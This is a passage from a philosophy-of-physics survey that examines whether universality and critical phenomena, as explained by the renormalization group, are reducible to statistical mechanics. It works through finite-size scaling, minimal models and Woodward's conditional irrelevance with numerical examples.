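On explanatory irreducibility, they use Butterfield's functions, which steepen toward a jump, to show how a large finite magnet approximates an infinite one. But they reject as a cheat Butterfield's allowance that the thermodynamic limit can count as part of statistical mechanics. Taking the limit is mathematically equivalent to dividing a fixed volume of matter into ever more, ever smaller particles, so it describes continuous matter, whereas the reducing theory is supposed to be about atoms. An explanation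 that uses the limit must therefore also show why the result holds for finite bodies.

### A temperature curve that bends back

Menon and Callender think phase transitions are conceptually novel only if we insist on a perfect match between the thermodynamic kind and a statistical one. The standard definition, a singularity in the free energy, isn't a perfect match even for infinite systems. Neither star clusters, whose gravity acts over long distances, nor clusters of sodium atoms have a well-defined thermodynamic limit. Yet physicists find abrupt changes in such systems that look like phase transitions.

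One alternative definition applies to isolated systems with a fixed energy E. Let Ω(E) be the number of microscopic states with that energy. The entropy is S = k ln Ω(E), and the temperature follows from its slope:

1/T = dS/dE

On this definition, an abrupt transition such as melting occurs when adding energy lowers the system's temperature over some range, a property physicists call negative heat capacity.

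A small cluster can behave this way because a half-melted state needs a boundary between solid and liquid, and the boundary reduces the number of available states. The number of particles at the boundary grows as N^(2/3), so the loss of entropy per particle shrinks as N^(−1/3). As an illustration, let e be the fraction of the melting energy that the cluster has absorbed, choose units in which the melting temperature is 1, and take the entropy per particle to be

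s = e − (1/2) N^(−1/3) sin²(πe)

For a thousand particles, the temperature rises to 1.19 at e = 0.25, falls through 1 at e = 0.5 to 0.86 at e = 0.75, and returns to 1. So three different energies have the same temperature, 1. For a million particles, the temperature varies only between 0.985 and 1.016. In the infinite limit the curve becomes flat, which agrees with a theorem of Léon van Hove that rules out back-bending in that limit.

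The flat stretch in the limit corresponds to the singularity in the usual definition, so the finite definition includes the infinite case. A rival definition uses the zeros of the partition function in the complex plane and picks out nearly the same transitions. Menon and Callender infer that phase transitions may not even be conceptually novel. However, back-bending identifies only abrupt transitions. Physicists have extended the approach to continuous transitions with some success, but the definition doesn't explain why two substances share an exponent.

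### Why a class is harder to explain than a single system

Menon and Callender distinguish two explanations that use the renormalization group. One concerns the critical behavior of a single system, and they think it raises no new problem. The method treats the correlation length as infinite. The correlation length diverges because the susceptibility (the response of the magnetization to a small field) diverges, and the susceptibility diverges because the free energy has a singularity. So the idealization is the same one used in the ordinary theory of phase transitions, and the same justification applies.

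The other explanation is of why a whole class of systems behaves alike, and here Menon and Callender think the antireductionist has a strong initial case. Infinite systems have a general reason to behave alike, because their descriptions flow to a common fixed point. A finite system's width gives it a characteristic length, so its flow never settles at a critical fixed point. We could calculate the flows of many large finite systems and find that they end up close together, but Menon and Callender concede that this would only reveal universality, not explain it. Butterfield's strategy also seems unavailable, because his functions approach a jump gradually, whereas a point in the flow either is a fixed point or isn't.

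### Treating size as a parameter

Menon and Callender's answer starts by adding the system's size to its list of couplings. Coarse-graining by a factor b reduces the width of a cubic sample from L lattice spacings to L/b, so 1/L grows by a factor of b and behaves like a relevant parameter with y = 1. (They use 1/N, where N is the number of sites, which grows faster but serves the same purpose.) Infinite systems stay on the surface where 1/L = 0, but every finite system starts outside this surface and eventually moves away from the critical fixed point, even at the critical temperature.

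This is less of a problem for the reductionist than it seems, because 1/L starts out tiny in any ordinary sample. Its effect becomes noticeable only when the correlation length is about as large as the sample, which physicists call finite-size crossover. The correlation length is roughly t^(−ν) lattice spacings, where t is the fractional distance from the critical temperature, so the crossover happens at about t = L^(−1/ν). The power law also fails too far from the critical point, because irrelevant couplings are still significant there. In the three-dimensional Ising class, they fade to below 1% of their original size only near t = 10⁻⁴.

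| Width in lattice spacings | Number of sites | t at which the correlation length reaches the width | Range of t between the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.026 | None |
| 100 | 1 million | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 million (about 1 cm) | 3 × 10²² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² |

These limits supply what Norton's account lacked. A centimeter of water can follow the power law closely over about eight powers of ten in t, while a cube of a million molecules has no such range. For the centimeter of water, the crossover lies about a billionth of a degree from the critical temperature, but the thermostat that brought the measured exponents near their theoretical values was steady only to 20 millionths of a degree. Gravity, which compresses the bottom of a sample more than the top, would also blur the transition long before the sample's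 width mattered.

The same idea shows what happens inside the crossover. Write χ for the susceptibility and γ for the exponent with which it diverges. Coarse-graining by a factor b relates a sample to a smaller one farther from the critical temperature:

χ(t, 1/L) = b^(γ/ν) χ(b^(1/ν) t, b/L)

Choosing b = L shrinks the sample to a single block and gives

χ = L^(γ/ν) X(L^(1/ν) t)

where X is a smooth function, since it describes a finite system. Physicists call this relation finite-size scaling. When L^(1/ν) t is large, X falls off in such a way that L cancels, and we recover the ordinary power law χ ∝ t^(−γ). Closer in, the susceptibility has a rounded peak instead of an infinite one. In the three-dimensional Ising class, doubling the width of the sample makes the peak 3.9 times as high and moves it to a third of its previous distance from the infinite system's critical temperature.

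The exponents therefore have a meaning for finite systems, as the rates at which such peaks change with size. Menon and Callender point out that computer simulations must approximate critical behavior with finite lattices, but they regard a simulation as useful only while the correlation length is smaller than the lattice. Finite-size scaling removes that restriction. A physicist can simulate lattices of several widths at the critical temperature, where the correlation length is as large as each lattice permits, and read γ/ν from how the susceptibility grows with width. In suitable units, systems in the same universality class share the function X if their samples have the same shape and surface conditions.

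### When a finite system is large

Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, use finite-size scaling to say when a finite system counts as large. They hold that real systems are finite, and they represent phase transitions in these systems as "incipient singularities". To judge whether a large system's behavior is practically indistinguishable from a singularity, they compare systems of increasing size and check whether their properties converge on those of the infinite system, so they do not need to assume that the sample itself is infinite.

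By this standard, no fixed number of atoms makes a system large. A lattice 100 spacings wide behaves much like an infinite one when it is 1% away from its critical temperature, but not when it is 0.01% away, where an infinite lattice's correlation length would exceed 100 spacings.

The same reasoning applies to dimension, which helps determine a system's universality class. Lavis and colleagues count only the directions in which a system is infinite, so a film infinite in two directions and finite in the third has the critical behavior of a two-dimensional system. A real film 100 atoms thick should show roughly three-dimensional exponents until the correlation length reaches its thickness, and two-dimensional ones closer to its transition. A sample finite in every direction has dimension zero on this count. When physicists place a sample of water in the three-dimensional Ising class, they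 are describing its behavior while its correlation length is much smaller than the container.

The account still needs the infinite system as a standard of comparison, and it assumes that the trend we see as systems grow would continue. Explaining universality takes a further step, because the convergence of water on infinite water and xenon on infinite xenon doesn't explain why the two infinite systems agree. That explanation has to come from the renormalization group, and it refers to a fixed point.

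### Fixed points on the infinite surface

Menon and Callender acknowledge this gap in their own argument. Crossover theory shows why we can treat a particular large sample as if it flowed to the critical fixed point, but it assumes there is a fixed point to approach. They argue that a reductionist may use this structure because, once size is one of the parameters, the flow covers both finite and infinite systems, and the fixed points lie on the surface where 1/N = 0. Mapping that surface does not involve treating any finite system as infinite.

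We idealize when we apply the map to a real sample, and crossover theory justifies this idealization. So they agree with Batterman that understanding finite systems requires studying infinite ones, but deny that this makes universality irreducible. Reduction requires only that the microscopic theory be able to describe infinite systems, and they say that it can.

This last claim fits badly with their earlier strictness. If the reducing theory is the mechanics of finitely many particles, and adding the thermodynamic limit is a cheat, that theory has no surface at 1/N = 0. The two positions are compatible if the cheat is deriving thermodynamics from the infinite system and stopping there, because in the case of universality they go on to show how close finite systems come to the infinite one. Their "core sense" of reduction also permits mathematical truths, and facts about infinite lattices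 of spins can count as mathematics. A remaining difficulty is Norton's point that equating two infinite partition functions gives no information about the couplings. One can answer it by defining the rule on the surface as the limit of the rules for ever larger finite lattices.

On this reading, their defense succeeds against explanatory irreducibility as they define it. The defense depends on the flow being continuous near the surface, so that systems starting close to the surface stay close to the infinite flow for many steps. It also assumes that the fixed point exists and attracts the infinite counterparts of water and xenon. Nobody has derived this from the forces between their molecules.

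### Do indispensable fixed points have to be real?

Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, object that Menon and Callender don't analyze how the physicists' explanation of universality works, and so leave it unclear why the use of fixed points is harmless. They also reject Norton's view that the physicists give a covering-law explanation. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true. Approximately true premises may also be acceptable, but usually because we could replace them with more accurate ones, for instance by adding a small friction term to a simple model. We can't replace an infinite limit in this way if the explanation depends on it.

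Saatsi and Reutlinger grant the antireductionist that fixed points are indispensable. Some philosophers hold that we should believe in whatever is indispensable to our best explanations. Margaret Morrison, their main opponent, says of universality that "what happens at finite N is, in many ways, irrelevant". If fixed points are indispensable and have no counterpart in any finite system, then the theory of finite systems seems unable to account for something about critical phenomena.

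Saatsi and Reutlinger reply by distinguishing the factors a result depends on from whatever else its explanation uses. They hold that an explanation has to show how its result would change if certain factors were different. For critical exponents, these factors are the dimension of the system, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its forces. If a three-dimensional magnet were two-dimensional, it would belong to another universality class. The explanation doesn't consider what would happen if the fixed points were different while those factors stayed the same. On their view, only the factors the result depends on have to correspond to something real.

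In their account, descriptions close to criticality, but not at it, represent the actual fluid. The fixed point is needed to calculate how these descriptions flow and to state what the members of a class have in common, namely that coarse-graining brings them all near the same point. They compare this to different pairs of forces that add up to the same total force. Once we fix the rule for adding forces, it is a mathematical fact that the pairs have the same total.

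The analogy helps answer the objection that exponents vary with the fixed point. They do, because a change of dimension changes both. But the fixed point changes only because the dimension or one of the other factors does, much as the total force changes only when its components do. The fixed point is an intermediate result in the calculation, and we need not suppose that anything in the fluid corresponds to it.

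This is a good answer to Morrison, but Batterman's claim is different. He accepts that the theory of atoms correctly describes what fluids are made of and denies only that it explains enough. Saatsi and Reutlinger leave that question open, and warn that this sort of irreducibility may be too common to be interesting. Their example is that nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, because each of the four parts of the city had an odd number of bridges. It is hard to see how to express this fact in terms of the atoms in the bridges, yet few people think it reveals a limit of physics. Their account still assumes that the fixed point has an explanatory role. They show that we can accept this role without believing that matter is infinite, but they don't explain it in terms of finite systems.

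### Two limits in the wrong order

Palacios, in *Phase Transitions*, tries to supply a finite counterpart of the fixed point. She observes that the usual treatment of a critical point takes both the number of particles N and the number of coarse-graining steps n to infinity. The order of the limits matters, because a critical system reaches the critical fixed point if N goes to infinity first, whereas a finite system coarse-grained without end always reaches a trivial one.

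The second limit is a problem only if we take it, and Palacios argues that for a finite system we should stop after a finite number of steps. As the steps are repeated, a large system close to its critical temperature approaches the critical fixed point, stays near it for a while, and then moves away. While it is nearby, we can calculate its exponents as we would at the fixed point, because the rule is nearly linear throughout that neighborhood.

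The Ising values used earlier illustrate this for a sample 30 million spacings wide, at a distance t = 10⁻⁸ from its critical temperature, with the block width doubling at each step.

| Doublings | Share of the slowest irrelevant coupling left | Coarse-grained distance from the critical temperature | Block width as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
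| 10 | 0.003 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | No longer small | 0.03 |

Between the ninth and twelfth doublings, all three quantities are below 0.01. The irrelevant couplings have nearly vanished, and neither the temperature nor the size of the sample has had a noticeable effect yet. A system can therefore be more or less close to a fixed point, even though a point is either fixed or not. Menon and Callender took the lack of "almost" fixed points as part of the case against reduction, but a finite system only needs to pass close enough to a fixed point for the calculation to be accurate.

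Palacios cites several kinds of support. Wilson and John Kogut showed in 1974, for an idealized case, that a flow starting near the critical surface lingers near the fixed point. Mei Yin derived a bound in 2011 on the error of treating the rule as linear there. Simulations also show the approach and departure. Shang-keng Ma tried in 1976 to follow the couplings themselves, but couldn't calculate them accurately enough. In 1984 Pawley, Swendsen, Wallace and Wilson worked from correlations between spins instead. Their finite Ising lattice behaved like an infinite one after two rounds of coarse-graining, and then drifted toward a trivial fixed point. (Palacios describes the lattice as square, but the paper's title refers to the simple-cubic model.)

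She concludes that thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics here, in a sense that combines Nagel's deduction with taking limits. Such a reduction may use a limit only if realistic finite systems come close to the limiting values. Her argument is more complete than Menon and Callender's because it explains how a finite flow can serve in place of an infinite one. It still assumes that a critical fixed point exists, since the flow lingers only near that point and the error bound measures how far the rule departs from its linear form there. She does not claim that physicists can do without infinite limits, which simplify calculations and remove effects of the sample's edges.

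### Batterman's reply and what draws the flows together

Batterman still answers that the flow around a fixed point explains how large finite systems behave, and that finding the fixed point takes an infinite system. In a 2017 footnote that Palacios quotes, he challenges anyone who calls the infinite limits a mere convenience to show how to find a fixed point without infinitely many steps.

The 1984 simulations meet part of this challenge, since they give information about critical behavior from a finite lattice and a few steps. The Migdal-Kadanoff rule meets another part, since its fixed point solves a single equation. Batterman could reply that these methods give the values of the exponents, whereas he asked why they agree. On his account, the flows of water and xenon pass close to each other because both are near the same fixed point. Without the fixed point, we can only observe that the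 flows happen to be close together.

But the coarse-graining rule itself gives a reason for this closeness. When two descriptions differ only in irrelevant directions, each step reduces the difference. In the three-dimensional Ising class, even the slowest such difference shrinks to about 56% with every doubling, so only 0.3% remains after ten doublings. This holds for two finite samples as long as the blocks remain much smaller than either sample. The lopsidedness of a sum of random variables likewise shrinks with each doubling, whether or not we add up infinitely many. The finite systems become alike because of the steps they go through, and the fixed point is where the shrinking would end if those steps continued forever.

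If this is right, Menon and Callender conceded too much when they said that there is no general reason for finite systems to end up near each other. Because the rule is smooth, two descriptions that have come close together also respond almost identically to a small change in temperature, so they follow power laws with nearly the same exponents.

Batterman's argument is still persuasive as a claim about how we know this. The figure of 56% comes from the rule near the fixed point, and physicists normally find the region where differences shrink by locating the fixed point and examining its surroundings. Nobody has proved that the differences shrink farther away, where the description of a real fluid begins. A reductionist who wanted to avoid fixed points would have to prove directly that the differences shrink for a range of finite systems, which would be much harder than the usual calculation.

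The dispute also depends on what we want to explain. In finite systems, the shrinking of differences explains approximate agreement over a limited range of temperatures. Exact equality of the exponents holds only between infinite models, and explaining it requires infinite systems. No experiment on finite samples could show exact equality.

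## Shared features or irrelevant details: what does the explaining

According to the third premise, we explain why different systems follow the same pattern by showing that their differences do not affect it. Lange and Reutlinger object that the systems' shared features explain the common pattern. Much of this dispute has been about models that reproduce the behavior of real systems but resemble them in almost no other respect.

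### A fluid made of hopping dots

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, discuss the lattice gas automaton, a model of a fluid. Identical particles hop along the lines of a hexagonal grid, all at the same speed. When particles meet at a grid point, a rule sends them off in new directions without changing their number or total momentum. Averages over many grid points closely follow the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. In a channel, for example, the average momentum is zero at the walls, greatest in the middle, and 75% of the maximum halfway between, as in slowly flowing water.

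Many philosophers hold that a model explains by accurately representing something in its target, such as the causes or mechanisms at work. Batterman and Rice call these "common features accounts" and think they fail here, since the lattice gas gets nearly everything about water molecules wrong. They call it a minimal model, which, in a phrase they take from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, "most economically caricatures the essential physics". On their account the model explains because it lies in the same universality class as water, and because coarse-graining a whole space of possible systems can demonstrate this. The demonstration should answer three questions:

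1. Why are the features that the systems share necessary for the behavior?
2. Why do the remaining details make no difference?
3. Why do such different systems have those features in common?

For the lattice gas, the shared features are locality (particles affect only their neighbors), conservation and symmetry. The model can leave out the details of real molecules, but its grid must be symmetric enough, which is why it is hexagonal. On a square grid, where particles can move in only four directions, the flow depends on its direction relative to the grid, and the model doesn't behave like water.

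### Lange's objections

Lange (2015) raises three objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*. If belonging to the same universality class lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, but scientists never explain a simple model by a messy real system. Belonging to the same class also looks like a common feature, so the minimal model account may itself be one of the common-features accounts it opposes. Finally, a symmetry can explain a fluid's behavior even if we can't explain why the fluid has that symmetry.

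*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange mistakes what they want to explain. They want to explain a pattern that many systems exhibit, and the explanation is the demonstration that identifies the class of those systems. The lattice gas does not explain water, so there is no asymmetry to account for. This answers Lange's objection, but it gives the minimal model little role in the explanation. If the demonstration explains the pattern, the lattice gas is one more member of the class, useful mainly because it is easy to simulate.

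The same defense says we can't use the lattice gas to explain water until we know that their resemblance is more than a coincidence. Lange can accept this and treat it as a point about evidence. A doctor needs a test to know that an infection is causing a fever, but the infection explains the fever and the test does not. Lange's objection is strongest against the question of why different systems have the features they share. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself. It cannot answer this one because coarse-graining shows that dimension matters, but not why a flask of water and a flask of xenon are both three-dimensional. We don't need to know that to understand why their exponents agree.

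The question of why the other details make no difference is harder to set aside. Flowing to the same fixed point is a common feature of the systems, as Lange says, but we can establish it only by showing that coarse-graining removes the differences between them.

### Dimension, symmetry and Fisher's provisos

In 2017 Reutlinger called explaining universality by shared features the "commonality strategy". According to Reutlinger, renormalization group explanations use this everyday strategy, citing dimension and symmetry.

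Batterman replies that we also need to know why those features matter and others don't. In the passage about solving Schrödinger's equation by computer, Fisher describes the theorist's job as explaining why "and subject to what provisos" the exponents depend only on dimension and symmetry. Lange cites another passage from the same lectures, in which Fisher compares a good model to a political cartoon that captures a face in a few strokes. Batterman agrees with the comparison but asks what makes those strokes the important ones.

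The history of the subject supports Batterman. Mean field theory also accounted for the agreement between substances, but its exponents don't vary with dimension, so a physicist who trusted it would have listed dimension among the irrelevant details. Physicists had to analyze fluctuations to find the right features.

Fisher's provisos matter too, because dimension and symmetry do not always fix the exponents. One example is the two-dimensional Ising model with some sites allowed to be empty. If empty sites are rare, β is 1/8 as before. As the energy of an empty site falls, the transition moves to lower temperatures until it reaches a tricritical point, where β changes to 1/24. Beyond that point the transition is abrupt. The dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces are the same at the tricritical point as before, but when the system comes ten times closer to its critical temperature,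 its order parameter falls to 91% of its previous value instead of 75%.

The renormalization group accounts for this with a second fixed point that has the same symmetry but an extra relevant direction, so a system reaches it only if someone adjusts one more quantity. Dimension, symmetry and range of forces therefore fix the exponents only if nobody has made that extra adjustment. A defender of the commonality strategy could add the number of relevant directions to the list of shared features, but that number is a property of the flow, and we can't determine it from the systems beforehand.

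Still, shared features and irrelevant details are less opposed than the debate suggests. If the critical exponents depend only on certain features, then systems that share those features have the same exponents, however else they differ. So proving that the shared features are sufficient also proves that the other differences are irrelevant. We also need both for a full explanation, because the irrelevance of molecular mass doesn't explain why β differs between the Ising and XY classes, and the number of components in the order parameter doesn't explain why mass is irrelevant. If we add Batterman's own requirement that the explanation cover the dependence on dimension and symmetry, the third premise is sound, but it gives no special role to irrelevance.

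### Which version of the renormalization group explains universality

*On the Renormalization Group Explanation of Universality* (Franklin 2018) argues that only one version of the method explains universality. The block-spin (or real-space) version starts with spins on a lattice. The field-theoretic version starts with a smooth field φ, the local value of the order parameter, and an energy function containing powers of φ and a term for how sharply φ varies in space. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019) lists the steps. Physicists choose the order parameter with its dimension and symmetry, write down the standard terms, and add any further terms needed to describe a particular substance. They then coarse-grain, sort the terms into relevant and irrelevant ones, and repeat the procedure for other substances.

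The sorting is simple in four dimensions if we ignore interactions between fluctuations. Doubling the block width multiplies the coefficient of φ^m by 2^(4−m).

| Term | Factor for each doubling | Factor after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 8 | About 1 billion |
| φ² | 4 | About 1 million |
| φ³ | 2 | 1,024 |
| φ⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| φ⁵ | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| φ⁶ | 1/4 | 0.000001 |

Higher powers shrink even faster, and all powers above φ⁴ still shrink in dimensions just below four. One calculation thus covers an unlimited list of possible differences between substances, which is a good reason to prefer the field-theoretic version. A block-spin calculation usually follows a few couplings in a few chosen models, so it may give two lattices the same exponent without showing why every other lattice should have it. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, credits Franklin with a similar distinction between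 merely comparing two renormalization group explanations and giving a unified one.

Batterman calls it a myth that there are two kinds of explanation here. The table shows why he objects to an energy function with only even powers of φ. The odd powers φ and φ³ grow, so omitting them from the description of a real fluid would not be a harmless simplification.

Franklin's procedure has an answer, because a physicist can put the odd powers back in. Adjusting the pressure cancels the φ term. Measuring φ from a slightly different zero cancels the φ³ term, because the shift produces another φ³ term from φ⁴ that can be made equal and opposite to the original. The first odd power left is φ⁵, which shrinks under renormalization. So for fluids, the symmetry can be a result of the calculation rather than an assumption.

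Batterman's demand for a link to the atomic scale is harder to meet. Following Fisher, he places φ at an intermediate scale, between tens of angstroms and a few microns, and says the studies connecting φ to the atoms rely on real-space methods. The field-theoretic version gives the better general argument that details are irrelevant, but it doesn't connect φ to the atoms.

### Scale invariance from below

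In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin defends a modest kind of reduction. He thinks the renormalization group explains universality better than any account in terms of molecules could, and he doesn't want to replace it. He calls a higher-level explanation reducible if lower-level facts account for each dependency it cites and justify each detail it omits. The renormalization group's omissions rest on scale invariance, which means that the system looks statistically the same at every magnification. According to Franklin, earlier reductionists never explained why the method may assume scale invariance.

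A power law has no characteristic length. At the critical point of the three-dimensional Ising model, the correlation between two spins falls off roughly as 1/r^1.04, so quadrupling the distance always reduces the correlation by a factor of about 4.2, whether the starting distance is ten lattice spacings or ten thousand. An exponential such as exp(−r/ξ), by contrast, falls by a factor of 4.5 between ξ/2 and 2ξ but by a factor of more than three million between 5ξ and 20ξ.

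Franklin's explanation of scale invariance in a fluid has four steps:

1. The latent heat, the energy needed to turn liquid into vapor, shrinks to zero at the critical point.
2. The compressibility diverges there, so a tiny change in pressure causes a huge change in volume.
3. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, so the fluid contains bubbles of all sizes. Critical opalescence makes them visible.
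4. These fluctuations span so many molecules that details tied to a particular length make no difference to them.

In a magnet, patches of flipped spins take the place of bubbles. Franklin allows the process that produces scale invariance to differ from one substance to another, as long as the differences turn out to be irrelevant. Real systems are scale invariant only over a limited range of lengths, and he considers this enough. The infinite correlation length is then an approximation in Norton's sense, not an idealization.

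The argument is less bottom-up than it appears, because latent heat and compressibility are thermodynamic quantities. The compressibility is also proportional to the sum of the density correlations in the fluid, so its divergence is another way of describing the long-range fluctuations, which still need a molecular explanation. Franklin suggests that a fluid's critical point is where the molecules' kinetic energy equals the energy binding them together, and that a magnet's is where thermal energy exceeds the energy needed to break alignment.

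A chain of spins shows that comparing energies is not enough. Reversing a block of neighboring spins takes 4J of energy however long the block is, because only the bonds at its two ends break. When kT = 4J, thermal energy equals that amount, so by Franklin's reasoning patches of every size should form, but the correlation length is only about 0.7 of a lattice spacing. Comparing energies leaves out how many ways the system can be disordered, which is where dimension matters.

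Exact solutions close the gap for the square lattice. They start from the coupling between neighbors and show that the correlation length diverges at a particular value of that coupling. Franklin concedes that quantitative models of bubbles in water do not yet reach the critical point, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents a full derivation. The square lattice makes that claim plausible, though his sketch does not establish it.

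Scale invariance also doesn't determine which universality class a system belongs to, since Ising, XY and tricritical systems all have it at their transitions. Franklin assumes that other reductionists have accounted for dimension and symmetry. He has a good reply to anyone who thinks the assumption of scale invariance comes from macro-level theory, as Morrison does when she calls the renormalization group a "source of physical information". The renormalization group gives wrong answers for systems that are not approximately scale invariant, and whether a system is scale invariant depends on its particles.

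### What the microscopic facts contribute

Batterman once argued that renormalization group explanations are not causal because they ignore causal detail. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, agrees that they are not causal but rejects this argument. Economists can explain a rise in prices causally without describing each buyer's psychology, so omitting detail doesn't make an explanation non-causal.

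Reutlinger himself argues that coarse-graining is not a causal relation. A fluid's energy function describes causal interactions among its particles, but coarse-graining relates one description of the fluid to another, and neither description happens before the other. He compares this to Lange's example of a father who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. The father fails because 23 is not divisible by three, even though causes brought him and the strawberries together.

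Sullivan replies that every abstraction relates descriptions in this way, even in explanations that everyone regards as causal. For her, the important question is whether the coarser description still represents the causes at work, which she calls having a "causal-tether". She thinks the coarse-grained energy function has one, because it describes the same fluid at a larger scale. Comparing different systems doesn't remove the tether either. African golden moles and Australian marsupial moles are not closely related, but their similar habitats causally explain their similar fur and claws. She concludes only that those who call the explanation non-causal have yet to prove it.

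Who is right matters little for the autonomy of macro-level theories. Both philosophers take the original energy function to contain causal information about the particles, and accept that a system with a different energy function could have ended up in a different universality class. Even a purely mathematical explanation can depend on such facts. In the strawberry example, the father would have succeeded with 24 strawberries. The microscopic facts about a magnet, such as whether its crystal structure favors one axis, determine which fixed point it approaches. The mathematics then explains why other magnets with different atoms approach the same fixed point.

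### Neurons that start firing slowly

The renormalization group applies to materials with many similar parts, which raises the question of whether minimal models explain anything outside physics. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often explain systems using models from the same universality class, even though the models and systems have very different causes and mechanisms. Lauren Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) gives an unusually precise example, which she presents as a minimal model explanation in Batterman's sense.

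In 1948 Alan Hodgkin found that nerve fibers respond in different ways to a steady electric current. As the current passes a threshold, some start firing at a definite rate. Others can start as slowly as one likes and speed up as the current rises, a behavior known as class I excitability. Neurons with very different ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, can share it. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that near the threshold, detailed models of class I neurons all reduce to a single "canonical" model, which we can write as

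dx/dt = η + x²

Here x is the state of the neuron and η is the amount by which the current exceeds the threshold. When η is negative, x settles into a resting state. When η is positive, there is no resting state, and x runs from minus infinity to plus infinity in a time π/√η. Each run counts as one spike, and x then starts again from minus infinity. The firing rate is therefore √η/π, so if the excess current falls to a hundredth of its value, the rate falls to a tenth. Like a critical exponent, the power 1/2 is the same for every neuron in the class.

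It is also possible to show why the details drop out. Suppose that a particular neuron adds a term ax³ to the equation, with a set by its channels. If we measure x in units of √η and time in units of 1/√η, calling the new variables y and τ, the equation becomes

dy/dτ = 1 + y² + a√η y³

The extra term shrinks as η approaches zero, much as an irrelevant coupling shrinks under coarse-graining. The rest of the spike also matters less. For example, two neurons might take the same time to pass the threshold region, but one needs 2 milliseconds to complete a spike and the other needs 5. They fire at 45 and 40 spikes per second if passing the threshold region takes 20 milliseconds, and at 9.8 and 9.5 if it takes 100.

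Ross uses the case against David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who hold that a model in neuroscience explains only if its variables correspond to parts of a mechanism. The variable x corresponds to no particular channel, yet the canonical model helps to explain why neurons with different channels behave alike. The case supports the third premise because, as with critical exponents, someone has demonstrated that the differences do not affect the shared behavior. It also supports the commonality strategy, since class I neurons share a type of threshold at which a resting state disappears and the neuron starts to spike repeatedly. The case does not involve infinitely many parts, although the exact square-root law again holds only in a limit.

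A neuron's ion channels affect its class more than a fluid's molecules affect the fluid's class. John Connor and Charles Stevens built a model neuron with an extra potassium current, called the A-current. The model can fire arbitrarily slowly with this current, but without it the firing rate jumps from zero. Changing one type of channel thus moves the neuron out of class I, whereas replacing water with xenon leaves the fluid's class unchanged. The canonical model explains why class I neurons behave alike near the threshold, but we have to know a neuron's channels to predict whether it belongs to class I.

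## What kind of autonomy survives the objections

Only one of the three readings of the universality argument's conclusion survives the objections, namely that most microscopic differences make no difference to the shared pattern. But it must be stated more exactly, because microscopic facts do matter in one sense. If all the molecules of a gas moved faster, its pressure would rise. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) defines a relation, conditional irrelevance, that allows for this.

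### Conditional irrelevance

Take an outcome E, some higher-level variables U and some lower-level variables L. An intervention is a change to a variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if three things hold:

1. Some interventions on U change E.
2. Some interventions on L change E.
3. Once we fix the values of U, no further intervention on L that is compatible with those values changes E.

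Without the requirement that L sometimes matters, the definition would also cover factors that never had any influence, such as the color of a falling stone.

A mole of helium at 300 K in a 25-liter box shows how the definition works. The ideal gas law, p = nRT/V, gives a pressure of about 100 kPa, where n is the number of moles and R is a constant. Kinetic theory gives the same pressure from the atoms:

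p = N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3V

Here N is the number of atoms, m the mass of each and ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds. Doubling every speed quadruples the pressure, so the speeds matter. It also quadruples the temperature, which for helium is proportional to m⟨v²⟩. If we fix the temperature, the volume and the number of atoms, we can speed up some atoms only by slowing others down, and the pressure stays the same. Replacing the helium with argon doesn't change the pressure either, because argon atoms are ten times heavier but move about a third as fast, which leaves m⟨v²⟩ the same.

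The third condition fails for some states of the gas, because the formula assumes that the atoms are spread evenly and move equally in all directions. If every atom moved straight back and forth between two opposite walls with the same energy, the pressure on those walls would triple and the pressure on the other four would be zero. If all the atoms happened to be in the left half of the box, there would be no pressure on the right wall. Such states are extremely rare. The chance of finding all the atoms in the left half at any given moment is 2^(−N), about one in a thousand for ten atoms and one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

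Woodward says the exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a state chosen at random has zero probability of being one. That is slightly too strong for the pressure at a given moment, because 2^(−N) is positive for every finite N and reaches zero only in the limit. Conditional irrelevance resembles the exact critical exponents in that its strict version holds only for an infinite system. A large finite gas comes so close to satisfying it that nobody could detect the difference. Woodward allows for such cases with weaker definitions that require the third condition to hold only for most values of L, or within the range of values likely to occur.

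### Which outcomes, and how much detail

Woodward's commentary on Batterman, *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, adds that autonomy comes in degrees and holds only relative to a chosen set of outcomes. The gas illustrates both points. If we squeeze the mole of gas into one liter, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for any substance. Van der Waals's equation, which accounts for molecular size and attraction, gives about 25.5 bar for helium and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. Temperature, volume and the number of molecules no longer fix the pressure at this density, because the kind of molecule changes it by more than 10%.

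Changing the outcome being explained has a larger effect than changing the density. Warming the original 25 liters by one degree at constant volume takes 12.5 joules for helium and 20.8 for nitrogen, although the gas law treats the two alike. Classical statistical mechanics overestimates the figure for nitrogen at 29.1 joules because it assumes that the two atoms of each molecule also take up energy by vibrating. Quantum mechanics shows that they can do so only in steps too large for most collisions at room temperature to supply. So the pressure of a dilute gas is autonomous from the kind of molecule, but its heat capacity isn't.

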